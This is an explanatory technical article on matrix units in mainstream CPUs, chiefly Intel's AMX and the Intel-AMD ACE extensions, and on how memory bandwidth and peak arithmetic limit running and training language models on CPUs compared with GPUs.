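# AI instructions and accelerators in mainstream processors, and what they change about who can train and deploy advanced models

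## Why CPUs are gaining matrix hardware, and what still limits them

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and programs. For most of the past decade, the heavy arithmetic of artificial intelligence ran on AI accelerators, which are separate chips designed mainly for that work, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). CPU makers have since begun to build similar hardware, called matrix units, into their own chips. Intel, Arm and IBM designs with matrix units are on sale, and the community around RISC-V, an open processor design that any chip maker may use, has proposed three versions. *CUTEv2* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such units "an essential feature in modern CPUs".

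How much difference matrix hardware in CPUs makes depends on the task. Running a model for oneself, serving one to thousands of users and training a new one at the frontier load a processor in very different ways, and a chip that does the first job well enough may be a poor choice for the other two.

### Matrix multiplication in a neural network

A neural network turns one set of numbers into another using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. A language model first splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a row of numbers. In a typical layer, each output number for a token is a weighted sum of all that token's input numbers.

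Take a toy layer with four weights, and two tokens of two numbers each. The rows of X are the tokens, and W holds the weights:

```
X = | 1  2 |    W = | 5  6 |    X × W = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |            | 43  50 |
```

The token (1, 2) becomes (19, 22), because 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 and 1×6 + 2×8 = 22. The token (3, 4) becomes (43, 50) by the same steps. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the layer needs 16 operations for four weights and two tokens.

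*Why (and how) matrix processing?* (2025), by José Moreira of IBM Research, attributes more than 95% of the computation in a large language model to matrix arithmetic. It uses Falcon-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, as an example. In that model, each token is a row of 4,544 numbers, and one of the weight matrices measures 4,544 by 18,176. Processing one token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter, or some 14 billion for Falcon-7B.

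### Four ways to do the multiplication

The oldest of the four routes is the ordinary vector instruction, which applies one operation to a row of numbers at once. Intel's AVX-512 instructions work on 512-bit registers that each hold sixteen 32-bit numbers, so a single instruction can multiply 16 pairs and add the products to 16 running sums.

AI calculations tolerate low-precision numbers, so chip makers support shorter formats. INT8 is an 8-bit whole number. BF16 is a 16-bit floating-point format with the range of a 32-bit floating-point number but fewer digits. Vector dot-product instructions suit these formats. Intel's version, AVX-512 VNNI (Vector Neural Network Instructions), takes four neighbouring pairs of INT8 numbers, multiplies each pair and adds all four products to a 32-bit running sum. This is the same pattern as 1×5 + 2×7 above, with four terms instead of two. One instruction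 does 64 multiplications across a 512-bit register, which took three instructions on earlier Intel chips. Arm's counterparts, SDOT and UDOT, do the same in 128-bit registers, with 16 multiplications at a time. Dot-product instructions use the vector registers a core already has, so they need little extra hardware.

A matrix extension goes further and multiplies blocks of numbers instead of rows, which saves power because less data has to move. Moreira compares two units that each perform 16 multiply-and-add steps at a time on 32-bit numbers. The vector unit reads three 512-bit operands from the core's registers and writes 512 bits back. The matrix unit is a 4-by-4 grid that reads only two 128-bit operands of four numbers each. It multiplies every number in one by every number in the other and keeps the 16 running sums inside the grid. The advantage shrinks when the matrices are small or badly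 shaped. For example, when software pads a 5-by-5 product with zeros to fill an 8-by-8 grid, only 24% of the grid's operations do useful work.

According to Moreira, IBM's POWER10 was the first mainstream CPU with a matrix unit. It keeps the running sums in the existing vector registers. Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension (SME) adds separate storage for these sums and computes them with outer products, which multiply every number in one vector by every number in another. Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) add tile registers, which hold small two-dimensional blocks. Ye and colleagues list the peak INT8 speed of one core in each family, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS): 2 for the POWER10, 4 for Apple's M4 with SME and 4.6 for Intel's Xeon 8580. In *Understanding Performance Implications of LLM Inference on CPUs*, Na, Jeong and colleagues tested a server with two 48-core Intel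 Xeon processors. Its peak BF16 speed is 25.6 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s) with AVX-512 vector instructions and 206.4 TFLOP/s with AMX, about eight times as high on the same cores.

The remaining option is to do the arithmetic outside the CPU core. A neural processing unit (NPU) is a separate AI unit on the same chip or package as the CPU, and programs reach it through its own driver. A data-centre GPU is a separate chip with its own fast memory. Both can devote far more silicon to arithmetic than a CPU core can, but software has to hand work over to them. This is a particular problem for a GPU when a model is too large for its memory. Some systems then keep the weights in the CPU's memory and fetch them as needed, over a connection that is slower than either chip's own memory. Na and colleagues started from this problem, since a CPU with a matrix unit can work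 on the weights where they are already stored.

### The doubts of 2020

Not everyone thought the matrix units announced by Intel and IBM were a good use of silicon. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (Domke, Vatai and colleagues, 2021) examined whether supercomputer users should want them, beginning with a year of job records from Japan's K computer. Among records that listed program functions, programs that probably contained matrix multiplication accounted for 53.4% of computing time. The records did not show how much of that time each program spent multiplying matrices, so this figure alone is not a strong case for matrix hardware.

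In a study of 77 standard scientific benchmarks, only ten performed matrix multiplication or called libraries for dense linear algebra. Linpack, the test used to rank the world's supercomputers, spent 77% of its time on matrix multiplication, but the average across all the benchmarks was about 3.5%. The study estimated that a matrix unit four times as fast as the existing hardware would have saved the K computer 5.3% of its computing time. An infinitely fast one would have saved 7.1%, because the rest of each program would have run no faster.

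The same study found a different result for neural networks. On an Nvidia V100 GPU, the matrix units sped up matrix multiplication alone 7.6 times and BERT, an early language model, 3.4 times. Most image models ran a little under twice as fast. Domke and colleagues called these improvements substantial. They also modelled a future supercomputer that spent a fifth of its time on AI. Even though they chose scientific programs that use matrix arithmetic heavily, a matrix unit with a fourfold speedup saved only 23.8% of the computing time. They saw little reason for scientists to campaign for matrix units, but advised against dismissing them, since they would spread anyway because of "market forces".

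Matrix hardware is now common in servers, laptops and phones, despite earlier scepticism, because AI work has grown and the hardware takes up little chip area. The matrix unit that Ye and colleagues designed has a peak of 4 TOPS and occupies 0.53 square millimetres in an old 14-nanometre manufacturing process. The earlier measurements of scientific code still hold for those programs. The warning about Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a program that isn't sped up limits the overall gain, also applies to language models, where the slow part is usually memory.

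### Two ceilings on speed

A processor's peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth limit how fast it can run a model. The peak arithmetic rate is the number of operations it can perform per second, which equals the number of cores times the clock rate times the operations each core completes per clock cycle. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can read from main memory per second. Which limit applies depends on how many operations the processor performs per number it fetches.

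Moreira calculates that multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N/2 operations for each number that moves to or from memory. With N = 1,000 that is 500 operations per number, so memory can keep even a very fast arithmetic unit busy. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector takes only about two operations per number moved, however large the matrix, so extra arithmetic hardware sits idle waiting for data.

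A language model responds to a prompt in two stages. During prefill, it reads the prompt and can process all the tokens together in each layer, as a matrix-by-matrix product. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it, and the product shrinks to a matrix times a vector. Both stages need about the same number of operations per token, but prefill processes tokens much faster.

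From this follows a simple rule for decode. A large model does not fit in a processor's caches, the small stores of fast memory on the chip, so the processor must read the weights again from main memory for every token it produces:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token*

Na and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B, whose 13 billion parameters take up 26 gigabytes (GB) in BF16. They measured one processor in their server reading ordinary memory at 233.8 GB/s. Because it must read all the parameters to generate each token, it cannot exceed nine tokens per second for a single user. The processor also has a small amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked beside it. HBM runs at 588 GB/s, which raises the limit to about 23 tokens per second. Switching from AVX-512 to AMX does not change either limit.

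During prefill, one pass over the weights serves every token in the prompt, so the speed limit becomes the processor's peak arithmetic rate divided by two operations per parameter. For the same model on one processor, that limit is about 490 tokens per second with AVX-512 and nearly 4,000 with AMX. A matrix extension therefore shortens the wait before an answer begins, especially after a long prompt, but does little for how fast the answer then appears.

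Software can raise the decode limit by reading fewer bytes per token. Storing the weights in INT8 instead of BF16 halves the bytes and doubles the limit. A mixture-of-experts model reads far fewer bytes still, because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

Operators who serve many people can also batch requests. If 32 users are each waiting for a token, one pass over the weights can produce all 32 tokens, and decode becomes a matrix-by-matrix product again. Moreira points out that batching makes no single answer faster. Users may wait while a batch fills up, and their answers end at different times, but the cost per token falls, which for a large provider determines whether the service is profitable. Batching also needs more memory, because the model stores intermediate values for each conversation in a key-value cache. For OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters,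 Na and colleagues put this cache at 288 GB for 32 conversations of 4,096 tokens each, which is larger than the weights. CPUs have an advantage here because server memory is usually much larger than a GPU's.

Real programs fall short of both ceilings. Ye and colleagues simulated a core with about the same peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth as one core of the Xeon 8580. The simulated core ran a small Llama 3 model 2.31 times as fast as the Intel chip. About a third of the gain came from letting the vector unit work while the matrix unit was still busy.

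### A server CPU beside a data-centre GPU

AMD's EPYC 9996, which went on sale in 2026, is a current top-end server CPU. Intel's next Xeon with full-size cores will not appear until 2027, according to Itdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*. The AMD chip has 256 cores and draws 600 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*, and AMD lists it at $14,904 per chip in orders of a thousand. It has 16 memory channels, each running at 12.8 billion transfers per second (AMD, 2026). At 8 bytes per transfer, that gives a memory bandwidth of about 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s).

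The figure below is an estimate because AMD's announcement does not include a peak for AI arithmetic. The estimate assumes that each core runs at the base clock of 2.55 GHz and completes two 512-bit BF16 dot-product instructions, or 128 operations, per clock tick.

The GPU in this comparison is Nvidia's Rubin, which now ships in volume and already runs at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Its arithmetic and bandwidth figures come from Nvidia's current product page. Older documents list its memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s, a figure Nvidia lowered in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The power figure is the one Nvidia assumes in the performance projections in its June datasheet. The price is a Morgan Stanley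 estimate for the largest buyers, which Tom's Hardware published.

| | AMD EPYC 9996 | Nvidia Rubin GPU | GPU ÷ CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak BF16 arithmetic | about 84 TFLOP/s (estimate) | 4,000 TFLOP/s | 48 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 12 |
| Power | 600 W | 1,800 W | 3 |
| Price | $14,904 | about $55,000 (estimate) | 3.7 |

Per dollar, the GPU has about 13 times the arithmetic throughput of the CPU but only a little over three times the memory bandwidth. The comparison is inexact because the GPU's price includes its memory and the CPU's does not, while the GPU also needs a CPU to work. An organisation that already owns CPU servers for other purposes can use them without buying either.

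The gap in bandwidth arises because a channel of ordinary server memory is 64 data lines wide, whereas each stack of Rubin's HBM4 memory has 2,048. Memory bandwidth limits GPUs too. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic on these chips doubled every 1.43 years between the mid-2000s and 2025, while their memory bandwidth took more than three years to double.

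For a model that reads 100 GB of weights per token, such as one with 100 billion parameters in INT8, the decode rule limits the EPYC to 16 tokens per second for one user and Rubin to 192. Sixteen tokens per second is faster than most people read. With a 10,000-token prompt, though, the EPYC needs at least 24 seconds before the answer can start, and Rubin needs half a second. Matrix hardware can shorten this delay on CPUs. Each of the 48-core Intel processors from 2023 that Na and colleagues tested has a peak of about 103 TFLOP/s with AMX, more than the estimate for AMD's 256 cores.

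### Why training asks for more

Everything so far concerns inference, the use of a finished model. Training repeats this arithmetic, called the forward pass, then adds a backward pass that calculates how to change each weight. If a layer computes Y = XW, and the matrix G contains the rate at which the model's error changes with each number in Y, then the correction for the weights is XᵀG, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The layer also has to pass GWᵀ back to the layer before it. Both matrix products are as large as the original, so training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, or six operations per parameter.

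Training also needs more memory than inference. The processor needs X again to compute XᵀG, so it must keep the intermediate results of every layer or recompute them, whereas inference can discard most of them immediately. The usual training methods also store two extra numbers for every weight, to smooth the corrections from step to step. In a 32-bit format, these take 800 GB for a model with 100 billion parameters, nearly three times the 288 GB on a Rubin GPU.

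Training processes text in large batches, up to 15,360 sequences at a time for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 according to Moreira, so nearly all of the work is matrix-by-matrix multiplication, and its speed depends on the hardware's peak arithmetic rate. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand Rubin GPUs running at their peak would finish in under two days, and ten thousand EPYC 9996 processors would take about 83 days. Real runs reach only part of the peak, and frontier models require considerably more arithmetic than this example. By this estimate, training on CPUs is possible but slow and expensive.

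The ten thousand chips must also exchange results during training. In the simplest arrangement, each machine processes its own share of the batch, and after every step all the machines add up their corrections to the weights. For 100 billion weights in BF16, each machine must exchange 200 GB. That takes two seconds over a fast network connection of 800 gigabits per second, and about a tenth of a second over NVLink, which connects the GPUs in a Rubin rack at 3 TB/s per GPU. Developers have ways to send less data, but slow links still leave processors idle, however fast they compute. Running a finished model on one server doesn't require this exchange.

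Large-scale training thus depends on thousands of expensive chips in one place, which has drawn governments' attention. Compute governance regulates AI through the chips and computing power it needs, for example with export controls on chips or reporting rules for very large training runs. Its advocates argue that chips are easier to detect, withhold and count than data or code, and that only a few companies can make the best ones.

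## Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions in Xeon servers

Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) are Intel's matrix instructions for its Xeon server processors, along with a dedicated multiplication unit in each core. The unit can do eight times as much INT8 or BF16 arithmetic per clock cycle as the core's vector instructions. Measured gains range from less than twofold to nearly twelvefold, depending largely on how fast a program can supply the unit with data.

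### From vector instructions to tiles

Intel first sped up AI arithmetic with the vector units its cores already had. A Xeon core with two 512-bit units could perform about 85 INT8 operations per clock cycle, counting multiplications and additions separately. The VNNI instructions, which reached Xeons in 2019, raised that to 256. To go further, Intel built a separate unit for matrices instead of adding or widening vector units.

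Intel published the first programming reference for Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) in June 2020, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel Updates Its ISA Manual with Advanced Matrix Extension Reference* (2020). AMX consists of eight tile registers of 1 kilobyte (KB) each and a Tile Matrix Multiplication unit (TMUL) that works on them (Intel, 2022). Because the tiles are separate from the multiplier, Intel could later attach a different accelerator to the same registers.

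The first chips with AMX were the fourth-generation Xeons of 2023, code-named Sapphire Rapids. Intel's tuning guide lists only twelve AMX instructions for them. Seven configure, load, store and clear tiles. Four multiply INT8 tiles and differ only in whether the inputs can be negative, and one multiplies BF16 tiles. Intel kept AMX in the fifth generation and in the current one, Xeon 6. The Xeon 6 chips with full-size cores, code-named Granite Rapids, also multiply tiles of FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16 but a narrower range.

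### One multiplication, instruction by instruction

A single BF16 multiplication takes the following instructions, where tmm0, tmm1 and tmm2 are three of the eight tiles:

```
LDTILECFG   shapes              set the size of each tile
TILEZERO    tmm0                clear the tile for the results
TILELOADD   tmm1, A             load a block of the first matrix
TILELOADD   tmm2, B             load a block of the second matrix
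TDPBF16PS   tmm0, tmm1, tmm2    multiply and add to the results
TILESTORED  C, tmm0             write the results to memory
```

The program first sets the number of rows in each tile, up to 16, and the number of bytes in each row, up to 64. According to Intel's *Code Sample*, it needs to do this only once, since the settings last until the program changes or releases them. On Linux, the program must also request permission to use tiles, because the operating system has to save up to 8 KB of tile contents whenever it switches the core to another program.

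Next come the two loads. A 64-byte row holds 32 BF16 numbers, so a full tile from the first matrix is a block of 16 rows by 32 columns. The tile from the second matrix holds a block of 32 rows by 16 columns, but in a special order, the VNNI layout, which puts the numbers that belong to the same sum side by side. Take the toy layer with the tokens (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the weights 5, 6, 7 and 8:

```
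ordinary order:   5 6        VNNI order:   5 7 6 8
                  7 8
```

The token (1, 2) now lines up with the pair (5, 7), which gives 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and with the pair (6, 8), which gives 22. Software must rearrange the weights this way, a step called packing, before the fast arithmetic can start.

The multiply instruction then computes 256 results at once, in a grid of 16 by 16. For row m of the first block and column n of the second, it performs

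*C[m, n] ← C[m, n] + A[m, 1] × B[1, n] + A[m, 2] × B[2, n] + … + A[m, 32] × B[32, n]*

and keeps each running total in the more precise 32-bit format, FP32. In practice a program repeats the loads and the multiplication many times before it stores anything. In Falcon-7B, where each token is a row of 4,544 numbers, every total needs 142 rounds of 32 products. The totals stay in their tile throughout, which saves reading and writing them each time.

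*BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (Cui and Liu, 2026) uses all eight AMX tiles, with two for the first matrix, two for the second and four for the totals. Four loads and four multiplications then update a 32 by 32 block of results, so each multiplication needs one load on average. Cui and Liu see the small number of tiles as a limit on AMX, since more or larger tiles would let a program reload less.

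### The arithmetic per clock cycle

Each BF16 instruction computes 16 × 16 results with 32 products each, or 8,192 multiply-add steps. It occupies the unit for 16 cycles, so a core completes 512 steps per cycle, or 1,024 floating-point operations, counting each multiplication and addition separately. INT8 numbers are half as long, so each result contains 64 products and each instruction performs 16,384 steps. This doubles the rate to 1,024 steps, or 2,048 operations, per cycle.

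| Peak operations per cycle, one core | AVX-512 | AMX |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 256 | 2,048 |
| BF16 | 128 | 1,024 |
| FP32 | 64 | not supported |

*Integer matrix multiplication at various precisions using AMX and IFMA* (van der Hoeven and Mezzarobba, 2026) also gives about 16 cycles for a full INT8 multiplication. Na and colleagues list a peak of 206.4 TFLOP/s for their 96-core server, which also matches 1,024 operations per core per cycle at 2.1 GHz.

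Some articles call AMX 16 times as fast as AVX-512. For example, *Intel AMX (Advanced Matrix Extension) Explained (Introduction)*, a blog post from the software company Fixstars (OmoriYu, 2025), gives theoretical peaks of 3,482 GFLOP/s per core for AMX and 217 for AVX-512. That ratio matches a comparison of AMX using 16-bit BF16 numbers with AVX-512 using 32-bit FP32 numbers. AVX-512 can also use BF16, which would halve the ratio to about 8.

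### Peak and measured speed

*CoX-MoE* (Son, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the peak BF16 throughput of one Sapphire Rapids processor as about 144 TFLOP/s with AMX and 18 TFLOP/s with AVX-512. *LIA* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports measured throughput for matrix multiplication with AMX of 20 TFLOP/s on Sapphire Rapids, about a seventh of the quoted peak, and 40 TFLOP/s on Granite Rapids.

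Part of the gap comes from comparing different chips. Peak throughput is 1,024 operations per cycle times the number of cores times the clock rate. A processor needs something like 56 cores at 2.5 GHz to reach 144 TFLOP/s, whereas the 48-core processors that Na and colleagues used have a peak of 103 TFLOP/s each. However, 20 TFLOP/s is still less than a fifth of that lower peak.

Calculating peak performance from the highest advertised clock rate also introduces error, because processors slow down under heavy arithmetic to stay within their power limits. Kouya (2026), in *Ozaki Scheme II Is Fast on CPUs Too*, timed INT8 tile multiplications on a fifth-generation Xeon with a maximum clock of 3.9 GHz. Each took 5.73 nanoseconds. At 16 cycles per multiplication, the core was running at about 2.8 GHz, so a peak based on 3.9 GHz would be almost 40% too high.

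The largest losses come from moving data into tiles. Kouya repeated the single-core test with increasingly large blocks of data, so that the tiles had to be loaded from memory farther and farther from the core. A core has two small caches of its own, L1 and L2, and shares a larger one, L3, with the other cores.

| Where the data is | Time per multiplication | INT8 speed of one core |
|---|---|---|
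| L1 cache | 5.73 ns | 5.72 TOPS |
| L2 cache | 7.55 ns | 4.34 TOPS |
| L3 cache | 36.47 ns | 0.90 TOPS |
| Main memory | 44.94 ns | 0.73 TOPS |

AMX can approach its peak speed only when a program loads a block of numbers into a nearby cache and uses it many times before fetching the next, because main memory is too slow to keep the cores supplied. With one 1 KB load for every multiplication, a core running at full speed takes in 64 bytes per cycle, or about 180 GB/s at 2.8 GHz. In the server that Na and colleagues tested, a whole 48-core processor reads ordinary memory at 233.8 GB/s, barely enough for one such core.

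Programmers can recover some of the loss. Kouya raised the speed on 32 cores from 5 to 27 TOPS by reorganising the program so that the blocks in use stayed in each core's L2 cache and all the cores read the same block of the second matrix at the same time. Running many multiplications back to back raised it to 51.6 TOPS, still only 28% of 32 times the single-core speed. Kouya attributes most of the remaining loss to loading tiles from L2 and L3 and storing results.

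Ordinary vector code comes much closer to its peak speed. On the same machine, AMX was about 22 times as fast as a 64-bit floating-point multiplication with AVX-512, although its peak per cycle is 64 times as high. Cui and Liu found a similar shortfall with Intel's math library on a 64-core server, where the BF16 routine was 3.74 to 5.09 times as fast as the FP32 one, against a theoretical ratio of 16. When they included packing time, the BF16 routine was only 1.46 to 4.34 times as fast. Packing matters most for small matrices, because packing time grows with the square of the matrix size and multiplication time grows with the cube.

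Measured speed is a better guide than peak speed to how well a Xeon can run a model, but US export rules score chips by peak speed.

### What AMX adds on the same machine

An Intel support page claims that Xeon processors with AMX run BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, up to 9.9 times as fast as the previous generation when it answers requests one at a time. The page also claims speedups of up to 8.7 times for a recommendation model and up to 4.5 times for training the image model ResNet-50. All three figures compare BF16 on a new chip with FP32 on an older one, so they include the effects of shorter numbers, newer cores and faster memory as well as AMX.

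Comparisons on a single machine are fairer. With OpenBLAS, an open-source mathematics library, OmoriYu found AMX 11.7 times as fast as AVX-512 on one core but only twice as fast on 112 cores. OmoriYu suggests that clock speed and software optimisation explain the drop. Clock speed can't be the main cause, since AMX would have to slow down almost six times as much as AVX-512 did. Given Kouya's results, a limited supply of data is a likelier explanation, because many cores compete for the same cache and memory.

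In *DualPace*, Lin, Wu and Chow (2026) compared a 12-core Sapphire Rapids CPU with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU. They timed the large matrix multiplications in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on batches of 1 to 1,024 tokens. The CPU took up to nearly 100 times as long as the GPU with AVX-512, and about 10 times as long with AMX.

Lin and colleagues also report that the AMX speeds in *LIA* were up to 4.5 times those of AVX-512 for Sapphire Rapids and up to 9 times for Granite Rapids. Both ratios imply the same AVX-512 speed of about 4.4 TFLOP/s, so the ninefold gain probably compares AMX on Granite Rapids with AVX-512 on Sapphire Rapids. The gain from AMX alone is probably closer to 4.5 times.

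AMX can also save energy. The hardware site Phoronix used a Xeon 6 to test an Intel library that removes visual noise from computer-generated images. According to the summary LinuxBot reposted in *Intel's Fantastic New Open-Source Demonstrator For AMX-BF16*, the library ran more than four times as fast with AMX and used 69% as much power, so each image took about a sixth of the energy.

AMX speeds up a language model's prefill but doesn't change the memory limit on decode, so the gain depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Suppose one processor runs Llama 2 13B at the speeds measured above: 20 TFLOP/s with AMX, 4.4 TFLOP/s with AVX-512, and memory that limits decode to nine tokens per second.

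| | AVX-512 | AMX | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt, 200-token answer | 22.8 seconds | 22.4 seconds | 2% |
| 10,000-token prompt, 50-token answer | 64 seconds | 19 seconds | 3.4 times |

A person chatting in short messages would hardly notice AMX, while someone summarising long documents would wait less than a third as long. These differences are estimated from two performance ceilings, not measured on a running model, but they show why one advertised speedup can't describe every use. Batching requests would increase the gain for short chats.

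A Xeon with AMX is still slower than a data-centre GPU, and the gap is widest in multiplying two matrices, the work that AMX speeds up. Lin and colleagues report in *LIA* that Sapphire Rapids reached 4% to 11% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, on that work. It reached 15% to 35% when multiplying a matrix by a single vector, where memory limits the speed.

Training consists mostly of such matrix products. At 20 TFLOP/s each, ten thousand Sapphire Rapids processors would need about 347 days for the 100-billion-parameter training run in the earlier example, even if they lost no time exchanging results. At Granite Rapids' 40 TFLOP/s, the run would take about 174 days. A company could fine-tune a small model on its Xeons, but AMX does not make them practical for training a frontier model.

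### Scientific programs on AI hardware

AMX multiplies only short number formats, while most scientific programs use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. This supports the doubts that Domke and colleagues raised before the first AMX chips came out. Researchers have since worked around the limit by splitting each long number into short pieces.

Cui and Liu split each FP32 number into three BF16 numbers and combined six tile multiplications to reach accuracy comparable to Intel's FP32 routine. On 64 cores, their method was 1.03 to 1.34 times as fast as that routine for matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and larger, but slower for smaller ones. For 64-bit numbers, the method was faster only with reduced accuracy, and the versions that came closest to full 64-bit results, with 15 or 21 tile multiplications, were never faster than the ordinary routine.

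The gains are much larger for numbers of hundreds or thousands of bits, which some mathematical calculations need but no processor handles directly. Kouya replaced each long number with its remainders after division by a set of small numbers. Each remainder fits in INT8, and AMX adds INT8 products without rounding error, so the exact result can be rebuilt at the end. This was up to 167 times as fast as a straightforward multiplication with MPFR, a standard library for such numbers. The comparison somewhat overstates AMX's advantage because the MPFR version uses very little of the processor's capacity. Van der Hoeven and Mezzarobba, who spent similar effort on AMX and on vector instructions for 52-bit integers, found AMX only modestly faster for matrices of about 128 by 128 and larger.

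*Accelerating Floating-Point Computations with Intel AMX*, a technical report from a US national laboratory, recommends mixing short and long floating-point formats on CPUs as a cost-effective choice when high speed is not critical.

### Chip area and availability

An AMX unit takes up 12% of the combined area of a core, its L1 cache and a 1.25 MB L2 cache, according to XPU.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86*. The tiles take up about a quarter of the unit, and the multipliers fill the rest. The article does not give a source for the 12% figure. Sapphire Rapids cores have a 2 MB L2 cache, so the unit's share should be somewhat lower there.

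Whether the matrix unit is worth 12% in area depends on how often it is busy. XPU.pub argues that many threads will seldom need matrix hardware at once, and prefers the approach of Arm and IBM, in which several cores share one unit. Sharing saves area when most cores are running web servers or databases. A unit per core gives higher peak throughput when every core is working on the same model, although the measurements above suggest that the caches and memory could not keep all those units busy. XPU.pub estimates that the AI Compute Extensions, the successor that Intel and AMD have agreed on, would add only about 3% to a core's area.

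Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba argue in *AUM* (2026) that reserving CPUs with built-in AI units for language models wastes resources, and they propose running general work on the same machines. A Xeon can switch quickly between AI and general work, which is harder for an accelerator built only for AI.

AMX is available in fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and in Xeon 6, according to Intel's support page. The owner may have to enable it in the server's startup settings (BIOS), and needs an operating system and software libraries that support it. An organisation that has bought full-size Xeon servers since 2023 therefore probably already owns matrix hardware, whether or not it uses it.

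Xeons before the fourth generation lack AMX, as do Intel's Core processors for laptops and desktops. The Xeon 6 models with small efficiency cores, which Intel builds for cloud services that run many light tasks, also lack it. AMD's EPYC server processors do not support AMX either, so software that uses it needs a second version for them.

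## The AI Compute Extensions agreed by Intel and AMD

The AI Compute Extensions (ACE) are matrix instructions that Intel and AMD plan to build into their future processors, so that one version of a program can use either company's matrix hardware. Both companies make CPUs that use x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers. They published the ACE specification in June 2026 through a joint body, the x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group. Neither company had made a chip with ACE by then, so all of its performance figures are calculated rather than measured.

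### Why two rivals agreed on one design

Intel proposed its AVX-512 vector instructions in 2013, and a decade later TechPowerUp called support for them "wildly spotty". Intel left them out of its new laptop and desktop processors from late 2021, because the small efficiency cores in those chips lacked them. AMD added them in 2022. Software makers could not assume that a customer's processor had AVX-512, so they either wrote a second version of their code or ignored the instructions. Overclock3D's *AMD and Intel confirm “ACE” AI Compute Extensions for x86* describes the joint standard as a way to avoid repeating this problem.

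Intel announced the advisory group with AMD in October 2024. Analysts at ABI Research attribute the cooperation mainly to Intel's weak finances and the rise of processors based on Arm's rival instruction set. Arm designs made up about 17.7% of server CPU shipments in early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD splits Zen 7 into three EPYC families for 2028* (2026). The two companies also agreed to support AVX10, the successor to AVX-512, at its full 512-bit width in all their CPUs. ACE depends on that agreement because it takes its inputs from AVX10's registers.

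When AMD reported in October 2025 that the group had accepted ACE, it spelled out the name as "Advanced Matrix Extensions for Matrix Multiplication", and observers expected Intel's AMX under a new label. According to HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions*, the 2026 whitepaper described a different design, incompatible with AMX, and most of its authors work for AMD. Intel had defined most earlier additions to x86, which AMD then copied or ignored.

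ACE keeps results in the same eight 1 KB tile registers as AMX, but fixes every tile at 16 rows of 64 bytes, whereas AMX lets a program choose the size. Operating systems that already save AMX tiles when they switch between programs should need little new work to support ACE, but a program written for AMX will not run on a chip that has only ACE.

### One outer product

An AMX multiplication reads both inputs from tiles, whereas ACE reads its inputs from two 512-bit vector registers and uses a tile only for the running totals.

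Each register holds 64 INT8 numbers, which the instruction treats as 16 groups of four. One register might hold four numbers from each of 16 tokens, and the other the four matching weights for each of 16 outputs. The AVX10 dot-product instruction multiplies each group in one register only by the group in the same position in the other. ACE multiplies every group by every group. With the toy layer's tokens (1, 2) and (3, 4), and groups of two instead of four, the results are:

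```
first register:     1 2 | 3 4
second register:    5 7 | 6 8

dot product:        19       50

outer product:      19  22
                    43  50
```

The dot product finds two of the four answers, and a program would have to rearrange a register and run the instruction again to get 22 and 43. The outer product finds all four at once. For full INT8 registers, each cell of the tile in row m and column n receives

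*C[m, n] ← C[m, n] + A[m, 1] × B[1, n] + A[m, 2] × B[2, n] + A[m, 3] × B[3, n] + A[m, 4] × B[4, n]*

With 8-bit numbers, one ACE outer-product instruction adds four products to each of 16 × 16 cells, performing 1,024 multiply-add steps. A dot-product instruction performs 16 × 4, or 64. BF16 numbers are twice as long and are processed in groups of two, so the outer-product instruction performs 512 steps and the dot-product instruction 32.

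| One INT8 instruction | Input read | Multiply-add steps | Steps per byte of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVX10 dot product | 128 bytes | 64 | 0.5 |
| ACE outer product | 128 bytes | 1,024 | 8 |
| AMX tile multiplication | 2,048 bytes | 16,384 | 8 |

An AMX tile multiplication is equivalent to 16 of these outer products performed in sequence. Both designs therefore do the same amount of arithmetic per byte read, but ACE needs both matrices in a special order, while AMX needs only the second reordered.

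### What the factor of 16 measures

AMD and Intel's whitepaper credits ACE with 16 times the "compute density" of AVX10 for the same number of input vectors, according to Mujtaba's *AMD & Intel's ACE Partnership Significantly Boosts AI Performance*. That is the ratio of 1,024 to 64. The headline of TweakTown's *AMD and Intel Unveil ACE* called this a "massive 16x AI performance leap over AVX", but Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions* pointed out that the speedup will depend on how each chip implements the instructions.

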